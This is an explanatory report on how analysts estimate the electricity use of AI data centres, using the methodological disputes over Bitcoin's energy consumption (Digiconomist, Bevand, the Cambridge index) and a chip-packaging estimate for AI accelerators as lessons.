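# Measuring AI Electricity Demand: Lessons from the Disputes over Bitcoin's Energy Use

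## What is being estimated, and what outsiders can see

Data centres are buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. They run websites and company software, and a growing share train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Even the 2025 figure is an estimate because nobody adds up the meter readings of the world's data centres. Analysts instead infer the total, mostly from equipment sales and assumptions about how heavily the equipment is used.

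Researchers faced the same problem with Bitcoin, a digital currency that depends on specialised computers around the world. From about 2017, academics, campaigners and the industry argued over how much electricity those computers used. Critics faulted the assumptions behind some of the most quoted estimates, such as the assumption that operators would keep running machines that lost money. In *Promoting rigor in blockchain energy and environmental footprint research*, Sai and Vranken (2023) reviewed 128 studies and found a lack of empirical data behind the models.

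Electricity planners need such numbers long before the demand arrives. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), by the energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives typical American lead times of about four years for a large gas plant and, on average, more than ten for an overhead power line. The latest expansion of a nuclear plant took almost twenty years. A large AI data centre often takes 12 to 24 months, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Utilities therefore commit money to plants and lines based on projects that developers have not yet built and may never build.

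Errors in demand forecasts can harm customers in either direction. Around 1970, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for two decades, and Washington State's public power agency began building five nuclear plants to meet it. Demand fell far short of the forecast. The agency finished only one plant and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and some customers in the region still pay for the abandoned reactors in their bills. California had the opposite problem in August 2020, when a heat wave pushed demand above planners' targets and nearly half a million people lost power over two days.

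Both dangers are present in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for thirteen US states and the District of Columbia. PJM uses its demand forecast to plan transmission lines and to buy generating capacity, according to *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. It buys the capacity at auctions, where power plants offer to be available in a future year, and customers bear the cost. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the independent market monitor's finding that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. The monitor and state ratepayer advocates have since urged PJM to delay its December 2026 auction until it removes data centres from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports their argument that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily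 and would threaten reliability.

In September 2026, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published a study of what would happen if PJM's forecast proved right and supply lagged. The modellers expected shortages on 0.59 days a year in 2030, nearly six times PJM's planning limit of 0.1. Without new data centres, the risk stayed below the limit.

### Power, energy and kinds of estimate

Power is the rate of electricity use at a moment, in watts or gigawatts (GW). Energy is the total used over time. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), but few sites draw their full power all year. The load factor is the average power a site draws divided by its nameplate or contracted power, so a site contracted for 1 GW with a load factor of 60% uses about 5.3 TWh a year. Converting that contract directly to 8.76 TWh overstates the site's energy use by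 two thirds.

Planners need both quantities, because peak power determines how many plants and lines a region must have, while energy determines how much fuel the plants burn. The two can also grow at different rates. In the US forecasts collected in *National Load Growth Report 2025* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), peak power rises by 3.7% a year over five years and energy by 5.7%. The report attributes the gap partly to the high load factors of data centres.

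Nameplate power is the maximum draw that a manufacturer or site owner states, and it needs care, because "1 GW" can refer to different things. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, distinguish the power that a data centre can supply to its computers from the power that it requests from the grid. The grid request also covers cooling and a margin for safety. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) links the computers' share to the whole: it is a facility's total electricity divided by the part that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.2 means 20% more for cooling and other overhead. If the 1 GW in the example above is the capacity for computers alone, and the PUE is 1.2, the annual figure rises from 5.3 to 6.3 TWh:

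energy (TWh) = computer capacity (GW) × load factor × PUE × 8.76

The IEA publishes estimates of these quantities by region in a data file, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Its report on AI and energy also warns that data centres often start with larger grid connections than they need and add servers gradually.

Analysts can estimate electricity use from the bottom up or from the top down. A bottom-up estimate counts devices, adds up their measured or assumed use, and includes overhead. Sai and Vranken write the total as *T* = Σ *ε*(*i*) × PUE(*i*), where *ε*(*i*) is the electricity that device *i* consumes and PUE(*i*) accounts for overhead. A top-down estimate infers electricity use from a total, such as a network's computing rate, an industry's revenue or a year's chip production. Many studies mix the two. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026), for example, forecasts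 PJM's data-centre demand by combining information on individual projects with an analysis of the whole market.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used both methods to estimate the electricity use of American cryptocurrency mining in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. For the top-down estimate, the EIA took Cambridge University's range for the worldwide Bitcoin network and assumed that 38% of the activity was in the United States, which gave 25 to 91 TWh for 2023. For the bottom-up estimate, it identified 137 mining sites, found the maximum power of 101 of them (10.275 GW in total) and assumed a load factor of 80%, which gave about 70 TWh. The bottom-up estimate falls within the top-down range, but this is weak confirmation because the top of the range is more than three times the bottom,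 and the bottom-up estimate leaves out 36 sites of unknown size.

Projections start from a base-year estimate of electricity already used, which analysts may later revise. The Berkeley laboratory's previous report estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) repeats that figure. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues lowered their figures for past years slightly, mainly because reported AI chip shipments for 2023 and 2024 were lower than before, and estimated 192 TWh for 2024. Their figures cover all US data centres, including those that do no AI work, and exclude cryptocurrency mining.

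A scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, while a forecast is what its makers expect to happen. Smith and colleagues give a reference case of 649 TWh for 2030, with bounds of 521 and 843 TWh that come from shifting every uncertain assumption toward lower or higher demand at once. They sometimes call the reference case a forecast, but they say they do not model technological breakthroughs or changes in grid power availability, so it is safer to read it as a scenario in which current trends continue.

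### How Bitcoin mining uses electricity

Bitcoin records transactions in a public ledger, the blockchain, in batches called blocks. Miners compete to add each block. A miner's machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of fixed length. The block counts only if that string, read as a number, falls below a threshold. No shortcut exists, so the machine tries one number after another, trillions of times a second. The winner collects 3.125 new bitcoins, worth about $222,000 at early March 2026 prices, plus transaction fees. Most miners join pools that share the winnings.

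Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software resets the threshold so that a new block still appears about every ten minutes. When the price of bitcoin rises, miners plug in more machines, this difficulty adjustment makes the puzzle harder, and the network uses more power without producing more blocks. Electricity use therefore depends on how much miners find worth spending and has little to do with the number of payments.

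The adjustment also lets anyone with a copy of the blockchain estimate the hashrate, the number of guesses per second that all machines on the network make together. A miner needs on average *D* × 2³² guesses to find a block at difficulty *D*, so the hashrate is that number divided by the time between blocks, about 600 seconds. The Congressional Research Service reports a daily average of about 26 quintillion guesses a second in March 2018, and between 840 and 1,600 quintillion in March 2026. Part of the 2026 range is due to chance, because miners find only about 144 blocks a day.

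Converting hashrate to power requires knowing the machines' efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the electricity a machine uses per trillion guesses. An Antminer S9, a popular older model, makes 14 trillion guesses a second on 1,372 watts, or 98 J/TH. A newer Antminer S19 XP Hyd needs about 21 J/TH. At 1,000 quintillion guesses a second, the network would draw about 21 GW if it used only the newer machines and 98 GW if it used only S9s. No outsider knows the actual mix. Sai and Vranken add that most efficiency figures come from manufacturers' data sheets, most of which independent auditors have not checked, and that owners can alter a machine's consumption by changing its clock speed or voltage.

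### How an AI data centre uses electricity

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that determine how a program responds to an input. Developers set those numbers through training, in which many synchronised accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations, such as graphics processors) process huge datasets. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both also use ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling.

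Training and inference load servers differently. In their reference case for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that servers run at 80% of their computing capability during training and at 20% during inference, because inference has to follow users' demand from hour to hour. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Raising both the idle draw and the inference utilisation to 30% increased their estimate for US data centres in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, a larger change than any other single adjustment produced. The IEA also describes repeated swings in server load of more than half of rated capacity within one second.

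AI has no counterpart to Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, so more chips produce more output. More efficient chips use less electricity per answer but also make new uses affordable, so total electricity use can rise or fall.

### What an outsider can observe

| | Bitcoin mining | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing | Public: anyone can infer the hashrate from the blockchain | No public measure; analysts start from chip shipments |
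| Machines | Built for one task, with published efficiency; mix in use unknown | Many chip types, doing tasks that load them differently |
| Operators | Scattered worldwide, some hidden | A few large owners dominate the biggest sites and hold exact meter readings |
| Response to power price | Machines switch off when they cost more to run than they earn | Spending follows expected future returns and hardly tracks today's power price |

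The biggest problem for AI estimates is the lack of a total comparable to Bitcoin's hashrate. A Bitcoin researcher who doubts a colleague's hashrate figure can recompute it in minutes, which narrows the dispute to efficiency and overhead, but someone estimating AI use has to buy the starting figure. Smith and colleagues took equipment data from three market research firms, and a cut in reported shipments changed their estimates for past years. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites David Mytton's review of 258 data-centre energy estimates, which found that many rely on proprietary data and are therefore hard to check.

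Bitcoin researchers have a second check, profitability, that has no good equivalent for AI. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners soon switch off a machine that earns less than its power bill, and estimators can exclude it. Cambridge's index relies on this reasoning. An AI company may run a data centre at a loss for years in the hope of later revenue, so outsiders can infer very little from the local price of power about how many of its chips are running. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, by the IEA's count, and the agency expects the pace of building to depend on investors' view of eventual returns.

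It is less clear whether Bitcoin's electricity use is easier than AI's to project far ahead. Xie and colleagues consider Bitcoin more predictable because its rules fix the supply of new coins far in advance, while AI demand depends on technical progress and competition between companies. But the rules do not fix the price of a coin. The Congressional Research Service describes a US Department of Energy study in which American mining uses between 60 and 480 TWh in 2028, depending on the price of bitcoin and the efficiency of the machines. On that evidence, Bitcoin's advantage is mainly in estimating current use.

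AI's electricity use is easier to estimate than Bitcoin's in one respect that could outweigh much of this, because its largest users are identifiable. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, yet it still accounted for 21% of mining in the Cambridge index that December, and miners operating illegally do not answer questionnaires. A gigawatt AI campus cannot be hidden in this way, because it needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and satellites can photograph it. There are also thousands of smaller data centres, but Xie and colleagues attribute most of the planning problem to the very large ones.

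The owners of those campuses know how much electricity they use, and their utilities bill them for whatever the grid supplies, but little of this information reaches the public. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, many American utilities do not publish detailed load data, and until recently they did not track data centres as a separate class of customer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which deals with carbon accounting for companies that use AI, identifies the shortage of operators' own data as the largest constraint on accurate figures. A disclosure rule covering a few dozen companies could remove much of that constraint, whereas no rule could have reached every Bitcoin miner.

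## Bitcoin estimates inferred from computing rate and miners' profits

Estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use started from two figures available from the blockchain, the network's computing rate, or hashrate, and the number of coins miners earn. The simplest method multiplies the hashrate by the energy the machines use per hash. Alex de Vries, who ran the website Digiconomist, instead divided an assumed share of miners' income by an assumed price of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the hashrate but excludes machines that would cost more to run than they earn. Each method needs at least one number that outsiders cannot observe, and most of the dispute over Bitcoin's electricity use was about those numbers.

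### Hashrate times efficiency

Written out with overhead, the first method is:

power = hashrate × average efficiency × PUE

Miners quote the network's hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a quintillion guesses a second, or a million terahashes per second (TH/s), so each EH/s draws one megawatt for every joule the machines use per terahash (J/TH).

*Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Bitcoin used 138 TWh a year and that the average machine needed 28.2 J/TH by June 2024. The miners who answered the Cambridge survey ran 268 EH/s, which was 48% of the network, so the whole network ran at about 558 EH/s. At 28.2 J/TH, that computing rate requires about 15.7 GW, or about 138 TWh over a year, which matches the report's estimate.

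Multiplying the hashrate by 28.2 J/TH gives about 138 TWh, which matches Cambridge's total but includes no separate allowance for cooling. Adding the 10% overhead that Cambridge assumes in its own index would raise the result to about 152 TWh. Either the 28.2 J/TH already includes the overhead or the 138 TWh leaves it out. The match also doesn't confirm the efficiency figure, because Cambridge probably calculated the total from it.

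Efficiency figures also go out of date quickly. The network's monthly average hashrate rose 34% in a year, from 778 EH/s in December 2024 to about 1,040 EH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). At 28.2 J/TH, that hashrate would need 257 TWh a year. But newer Cambridge results, which TheEnergyMag covered in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, imply only about 190 TWh. If the hashrate and the Cambridge estimate describe roughly the same period, the average machine had improved to about 21 J/TH.

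If the average efficiency of miners' machines is unknown, one can assume that every miner owns the most efficient machine on sale, which gives a lower bound on electricity use. De Vries did this for March 2018, when the network ran at 26 EH/s, and found that it would have drawn 2.55 GW if every machine were an Antminer S9. The IEA's *Bitcoin energy use* (2019) applied the same method to all of 2018 and got 31 TWh before cooling. It then raised the estimate to about 45 TWh, using data from Chinese mining sites where cooling and other overhead took 30% of all electricity.

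That adjustment corresponds to a PUE of about 1.43, far above what other estimators accept. Cambridge uses 1.10 and treats 1.20 as the worst case. De Vries tried to calculate the overhead of a mine in Inner Mongolia that journalists visited in 2017. Its 21,000 Bitcoin machines and 4,000 machines for another currency should have drawn about 32 MW. One outlet reported 33.3 MW and another 40 MW, so the PUE could have been anything from 1.04 to 1.25. The IEA was reassured that an academic estimate of 45.8 TWh nearly matched its own. But two errors may have cancelled out, because assuming every machine was an S9 makes the result too low and a PUE of 1.43 probably makes it too high.

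### De Vries's revenue method

De Vries thought the hashrate a poor guide. It does not show overhead, and it gives no idea of future consumption. In *Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem* (2018), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*, he argued from competition between miners. They keep adding machines as long as another machine earns more than it costs, and each addition leaves less income for the rest. In the long run, he reasoned, costs absorb all the income. Anyone who knows the income, and what share of the costs is electricity, can then calculate the electricity:

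power = daily income × electricity's share of costs ÷ (price per kWh × 24)

On 16 March 2018 miners received 1,837 coins, worth $8,351 each on average, or $15.34 million in total. De Vries assumed that miners would spend 60% of this on electricity at 5 cents per kWh. That is $9.2 million a day, enough to buy 184 million kWh, which is equivalent to a constant 7.67 GW, or 67 TWh a year. This is three times his lower bound for the same month.

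De Vries based the 60% on a calculation about one machine, the Antminer S9. Jimmy Song, a Bitcoin developer, had guessed that it cost its maker, Bitmain, about $500 to produce, with almost $300 for chips and, by his own judgement, $200 for everything else. Over two years the machine would use about $1,200 of electricity, which is 71% of its lifetime cost. Over one year the share would be 55%, and De Vries chose a figure between the two.

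A change in either parameter changes the estimate proportionally. De Vries noted that Bitmain paid about 4 cents per kWh in Inner Mongolia, and at that price the formula gives 9.6 GW. The cost of the machine matters as much. Marc Bevand, the method's most persistent critic, engineered mining machines and invested in them. His blog post *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, which he kept updating from 2017, pointed out that hardly any miner could buy an S9 for $500. Retail prices in 2017 ran from about $1,060 to $2,320. At $2,000 a machine, electricity's share falls to 27–37%, and even 37% lowers the estimate to 4.7 GW.

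De Vries replied in the comments that the retail price did not matter, because if miners stopped paying $2,000, Bitmain could cut its price or mine with the machines itself and still make money. Production would therefore continue until even Bitmain made no profit. He added that he had never claimed miners were already spending 60%, and his index put the share at 28% in March 2018. Bevand answered that the hashrate was rising because miners expected to recover the full retail price, so the equilibrium was still far off.

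So the two men were partly arguing about different quantities, one about future consumption and the other about current consumption. The *Joule* paper distinguishes them, estimating that the network was using at least 2.55 GW and could use 7.67 GW in the future. But on the day the paper appeared, the Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index on de Vries's website gave 67.1 TWh a year, or 7.66 GW, as the network's current use. Bevand later wrote that he had reviewed the paper for the journal and had asked de Vries to limit the claim to the future.

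To estimate present electricity use rather than the equilibrium, de Vries averaged miners' income over past days, reasoning that new machines take time to build after the price rises. The estimate therefore depended on the length of the averaging period. Bevand found that this period grew from 60 days in early 2017 to 439 days in March 2018, which halved the estimate because the price of bitcoin had been rising. De Vries said the length depended on market volatility, but he did not publish a rule that readers could use to reproduce it. The index also showed exactly 73.12146138 TWh for months at a time, including from July 2019 until at least January 2020. In *Bitcoin's energy consumption is underestimated* (2020), de Vries put the network at 87.1 TWh on 30 September 2019, while the index was still showing 73.12 TWh, and called the higher figure conservative.

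The public hashrate provides a check on the index. On 11 January 2018, Digiconomist's index stood at 40.24 TWh a year (4.6 GW), while the network ran at 16.2 EH/s. Together these figures imply that the average machine used about 284 J/TH. The Antminer S7, a 2015 model, used 273 J/TH, and most of the machines miners had added since were far more efficient. Cooling and the index's inclusion of Bitcoin Cash, a smaller offshoot currency, explain part of the excess but hardly all of it. Bevand's best guess for that day was 18.4 TWh a year, with an upper bound of 27.5 TWh.

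Bevand also modelled the income and power bills of ten machine types and found that electricity had cost between 6% and 39% of what they earned. De Vries objected that most of those machines had years left to run, and that electricity's share of income rises as a machine ages. He was right that the share rises. For an Antminer S5, it went from 15% on the machine's first day in December 2014 to 80% on the day in July 2016 when the reward for each block halved. But a miner who retired the S5 that day would have spent only 28% of its total income on electricity, less than half the share de Vries assumed.

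Those were years of rising prices, and electricity's share of miners' income behaves differently when prices fall. Owners keep running old machines they have already paid for as long as the machines earn more than their electricity costs. Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* put electricity at 100% of miners' income in January 2019 and at 31% two years later. That range is too wide for any fixed percentage to describe the network on a given day.

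De Vries's projection that the network might reach 7.67 GW during 2018 did not hold up in the short term either. The IEA's estimate for that year averages about 5 GW. The price of bitcoin fell by 80% between December 2017 and December 2018, and miners' yearly income fell from a rate of $5.6 billion at the time of his calculation to $2.3 billion. His method made any forecast of electricity use depend on the coin's future price, which nobody could predict.

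Digiconomist's estimate was nevertheless the one the news media quoted most often, according to the IEA, which placed it at the high end of the published range. Jonathan Koomey, who had studied computers' electricity use for decades, told ThinkProgress that "no credible analyst would ever do this". In *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (2019), he found Bevand's estimate and two others credible and saw serious problems in Digiconomist's. The report was a project of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group that paid for it, and Bevand was among its reviewers. Coin Center and Bevand both had an interest in low numbers, and de Vries asked Bevand about his investments. But anyone can repeat the test against the hashrate without taking either man's word.

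### Bevand's method: which machines still pay for their power

Bevand's alternative, in *Electricity consumption of Bitcoin* (2017), combines the hashrate with the history of the machines on sale. He divided the period from December 2014 to February 2017 into ten phases, each beginning when a maker released or withdrew a chip. For the upper bound, he assumed that all the hashrate added in a phase came from the least efficient chip then available that was still profitable, and that no miner ever upgraded. This gave an average of 238 J/TH, or 774 MW at a network hashrate of 3.25 EH/s. For the lower bound, he assumed that every miner used the newest chips, at 100 J/TH, which gave 325 MW. His best guess, 470 to 540 MW, rested on his judgement of how many miners had upgraded.

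Bevand lowered his upper bound from 861 to 774 MW after the Chinese manufacturer Canaan told him how many chips of one inefficient model it had produced. Those chips could supply 0.19 EH/s, which was less of the network's computing rate than he had assigned to that model.

To decide which machines "earn their keep", Bevand compared a machine's income with its power bill. Take a machine that makes 1 TH/s and needs *η* J/TH. It draws *η* watts, so in 24 hours it uses 0.024 × *η* kWh. If electricity costs *p* dollars per kWh, the daily bill is 0.024 × *η* × *p*. If 1 TH/s earns *r* dollars a day, the machine breaks even when the two are equal:

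break-even efficiency (J/TH) = *r* ÷ (0.024 × *p*)

Anyone can calculate *r* from the difficulty, the block reward and the price of bitcoin. On 26 February 2017 it was about $0.67. At 5 cents per kWh, the break-even efficiency was 0.67 ÷ 0.0012, or about 560 J/TH, and Bevand excluded three old chips that used more energy per terahash than that.

Because *p* is in the denominator, doubling the price of electricity halves the break-even figure. In the summer of 2025, miners earned just under 6 cents a day per TH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Update* (2025). To cover its electricity cost, a machine had to use less than 50 J/TH at 5 cents per kWh, and less than 25 J/TH at 10 cents. A machine with the average efficiency that Cambridge estimated for mid-2024, 28.2 J/TH, would have covered its electricity cost at the lower price but not at the higher one.

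### The Cambridge index

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance consulted Bevand and based its Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, launched in July 2019, on his idea. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers keep a list of more than 100 machine models, with the makers' efficiency figures adjusted on expert advice. Each day they calculate the break-even efficiency, average it over 14 days because miners do not react at once, and remove every model less efficient than that average. The lower bound is based on every miner using the most efficient machine, with a PUE of 1.01. The upper bound is based on every miner using the least efficient machine that is still profitable, with a PUE of 1.20. The best guess uses an average of all the profitable models and a PUE of 1.10.

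The Cambridge index assumes a constant electricity price of 5 cents per kWh worldwide. Cambridge chose this price after talking to miners, and its later survey found a median of 4.5 cents for electricity alone, which gives the choice some support. But using data from July 2022, Sai and Vranken found that raising the price to 10 cents cut the index's estimate by about 38%.

The cut is smaller than half, even though the break-even figure halves, because the efficient machines stay in the average. An invented network with four models, which need 30, 40, 60 and 90 J/TH, shows the effect. Suppose that 1 TH/s earns 12 cents a day, and that the older, less efficient models count for less in the last column (weights of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2):

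| Price per kWh | Break-even | Models still running | Average with equal weights | Average with age weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 100 J/TH | all four | 55 J/TH | 43 J/TH |
| 10 cents | 50 J/TH | 30 and 40 J/TH | 35 J/TH | 34 J/TH |

With equal weights the estimate falls by 36%, and with age weights by about 20%. Cambridge used equal weights when Sai and Vranken did their calculation but has since changed to age weights, so its index is probably less sensitive to the electricity price now. Doubling the price always halves the result of de Vries's formula.

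The profitability test works best when profits are small. When the price of bitcoin rises sharply, nearly every machine on the list earns enough to pay for its electricity, so the test excludes almost nothing. Energy Monitor reported that on 28 January 2021, after such a rise, Cambridge's best guess was 111.7 TWh, with a lower bound of 39 TWh and an upper bound of 260.4 TWh. Digiconomist's estimate that day was 77.8 TWh, 30% below Cambridge's. Bevand calculated that Digiconomist's estimates had averaged 51% above Cambridge's during 2018, although Digiconomist maintained that the two indexes were "mostly in perfect agreement".

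### The revision of August 2023

Cambridge had no data on how many machines of each model were running, so at launch it assumed that every profitable model contributed the same hashrate. In July 2021 it added estimates of the share of two old Bitmain models, which the data company Coin Metrics had inferred from patterns in the numbers that machines try. It dropped these estimates in May 2022 because they seemed to overstate the old machines' share, and at the same time excluded models more than five years old. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* gives the date of each change, and the centre kept the earlier versions.

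Under equal weighting, old machines could make up most of Cambridge's modelled network, because they make few guesses per second and many are needed to match the hashrate of one modern machine. This happened in December 2017, when mining became very profitable and models from 2013 and 2014 came back into the calculation. It happened on a larger scale in 2021, even though the industry was then short of space. China had banned mining, miners were looking for new sites, and even new machines sat in warehouses. A miner with limited space would fill it with the best machines available.

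Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, tested the old assumption against two kinds of trade records. The first was US customs data on mining equipment from March 2022 to March 2023. He converted the weight of the shipments into hashrate, using the guesses per second per kilogram of four Canaan models, and got 55.76 EH/s. Scaling this up by the US share of the network gave 147.35 EH/s worldwide, more than the network's actual growth of 130.76 EH/s. New machines alone could therefore explain all the growth, without old ones returning to service.

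The second check was Canaan's sales. The company's annual reports list how much hashrate it sold in each product series from 2017 to 2021, and Neumueller compared their ages with those in the old and revised models at the end of 2021:

| Age of machines | Old model | Revised model | Canaan's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 12.1% | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| 1 to 2 years | 20.3% | 27.6% | 12.4% |
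| 2 to 3 years | 27.1% | 28.7% | 19.7% |
| 3 to 4 years | 27.0% | 18.6% | 17.8% |
| 4 to 5 years | 13.5% | about 5% | about 5% |

The revised model gives a new machine full weight and reduces that weight by a fifth each year, so the machine drops out after five years. Cambridge took this schedule from the accounts of publicly traded mining companies, many of which write off their machines evenly over five years. The model also assumes that a new type of machine takes two months to reach miners and start running.

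The change lowered the estimate for 2021 by 14%, from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh, and the estimate for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed, because efficiency was then improving so fast that old machines soon failed the profitability test anyway. The hashrate stayed the same, so the whole correction for 2021 came from the assumed machines, whose average energy use fell from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH.

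Canaan's figures are not very representative of the industry, because the company accounted for only 17% to 18% of machine sales. Its 2020 series also sold poorly while Bitmain's sold well, which explains the low 12.4% in the second row. A machine sold in 2021 may not have started work until 2022, especially with freight disrupted after the Chinese ban, so Canaan's sales overstate how many of the newest machines were running. Neumueller also counted every machine sold since 2017 as still running, which overstates how many of the oldest were. The customs check has similar weaknesses, since machines imported in the last few months might not yet have been running, and the ratio of weight to hashrate came from Canaan alone.

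Neumueller concedes that the revised model may still contain too few new machines, but he preferred not to rely more heavily on one manufacturer. If the model does contain too few, the index is still too high for very profitable periods. Bevand had already written in 2019 that the index moderately overestimated consumption.

De Vries made the opposite criticism in his 2020 paper. He found that when profits peaked in 2019, miners mainly bought older models because these were cheaper and easier to get, so the common estimates were too low during booms. Both accounts could be right for their own years. On de Vries's evidence, efficient machines were scarce in 2019, and high profits made inefficient ones worth running. In 2021 space was scarce, and miners had to remove old machines to fit new ones. A model based only on income and power bills cannot distinguish the two cases, and a rule about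 machine age will fit one better than the other.

There is some evidence that the revised estimates are about right. Cambridge put Bitcoin's use at 70.4 TWh for 2023 up to 15 August, or about 113 TWh over a full year. Coin Metrics, which bases its estimate on patterns in miners' guesses, had published a figure of 117.4 TWh in June. The two results are within 4% of each other, much closer than in 2018, when published estimates ranged from 30 TWh (Krause and Tolaymat) to 105 TWh (McCook).

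### What the public hashrate settled

Nobody in these disputes seriously disagreed about the hashrate. It set a lower bound for every estimate, and critics could use it to convert a rival's total into joules per terahash and compare that with the efficiency of real machines. Because the hashrate record goes back to 2009, Cambridge could also recalculate its estimates for past years when it learned more about the machines.

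The 2018 estimates differed by more than a factor of three even though the hashrate was public. Some of that spread reflects the network's growth during the year. The range narrowed with information about equipment, such as Canaan's chip count and sales figures, customs records and traces of particular models in the blockchain. The hashrate also doesn't show how much electricity the network will use next year, which depends partly on how many machines the factories deliver.

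De Vries estimated those deliveries in his 2018 paper, and he believed he was the first to do so from chip orders. Morgan Stanley analysts had reported that Bitmain was ordering up to 20,000 silicon wafers a month from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, each with enough chips for 27 machines. If the orders continued all year, Bitmain could build up to 6.5 million S9s in 2018, which would draw 8.92 GW. That projection depended on the boom lasting, but it had ended by November 2018, when the academic estimate cited by the IEA corresponds to 5.2 GW for the entire network, including machines from earlier years.

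## AI estimates inferred from chip production and installed equipment

De Vries, now publishing as Alex de Vries-Gao, applied the arithmetic of his Bitmain projection to AI chips. *Artificial intelligence*, his commentary in *Joule*, estimated that the AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over 2025 (De Vries-Gao, 2025).

He had to estimate AI's electricity use because operators do not publish it. Google researchers once reported that machine learning used 10% to 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021. In its 2024 environmental report, Google called the distinction between AI and other work "not meaningful", and other companies at most published totals for all their data centres.

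Other researchers add up the servers that manufacturers have shipped, or work out the power of each data centre individually. All these estimates, like those for Bitcoin, require assumptions about which machines are running and how hard.

### From chip packaging to gigawatts

An AI accelerator combines a processor with stacks of fast memory in one package. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC assembles the leading accelerators, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Google, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). This process mounts the chips on a silicon base cut from a round wafer, so one can calculate how many accelerators a wafer yields from the size of the base. TSMC told investors in 2023 and 2024 that customers wanted more of this packaging than it could supply, so De Vries-Gao treated the company's packaging capacity as its output.

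TSMC does not publish that capacity. Financial analysts put it at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They estimated that Nvidia used 44% and then 48% of it, and AMD 8% and then 10%. Dividing those wafers among the two companies' products gives the following:

| Accelerator | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips | Watts each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 0.77 million | 400 | 310 MW |
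| Nvidia Hopper, 2023–24 | 142,701 | 29 | 4.14 million | 700 | 2,897 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 0.30 million | 700 | 211 MW |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 0.17 million | 500 | 84 MW |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 0.39 million | 750 | 295 MW |

The last column totals 3.8 GW. The wattage listed for each chip is its thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove, which is roughly the chip's nameplate power. For Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip at the time, de Vries-Gao halved Morgan Stanley's estimate of 14 chips per wafer because each chip needs two processors and Nvidia was having trouble making them.

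Four steps lead from 3.8 GW to the published range:

1. Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. If the other customers' chips draw as much power per wafer, the total is 6.7 GW.
2. A server contains more than accelerators. In Nvidia's own systems, the other components raise the rated power by at least 79%. That gives 6.8 GW for Nvidia and AMD alone, and 12.0 GW for all customers.
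3. Hardware seldom runs at its rated power, and buildings need cooling. A load factor of 65% and a PUE of 1.2 bring the figures to 5.3 and 9.4 GW.
4. Over 8,760 hours, that is 46 and 82 TWh, or 11% to 20% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimated for all data centres in 2024.

The two ends of the range therefore cover different sets of hardware. The lower figure leaves out every chip made for Google, so it is too low for AI as a whole even if its other assumptions hold. De Vries-Gao separately tested uncertainty about operating conditions by varying the load factor from 55% to 75% and the PUE from 1.1 to 1.3. Combining those extremes with both sets of hardware widens the range to about 4 to 12 GW, or 36 to 102 TWh.

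He found the result most sensitive to the load factor and the PUE. Both multiply the total from the earlier steps, so a 10% change in either changes the result by 10%, while a 10% change in the number of Blackwell wafers changes it by less than 2%. Over the ranges he tested, the PUE shifts the result by 8% either way and the load factor by 15%. The assumption about TSMC's other customers is less certain than either. It accounts for 4.1 of the 9.4 GW, and he could not check it because the specifications of their custom chips were not public.

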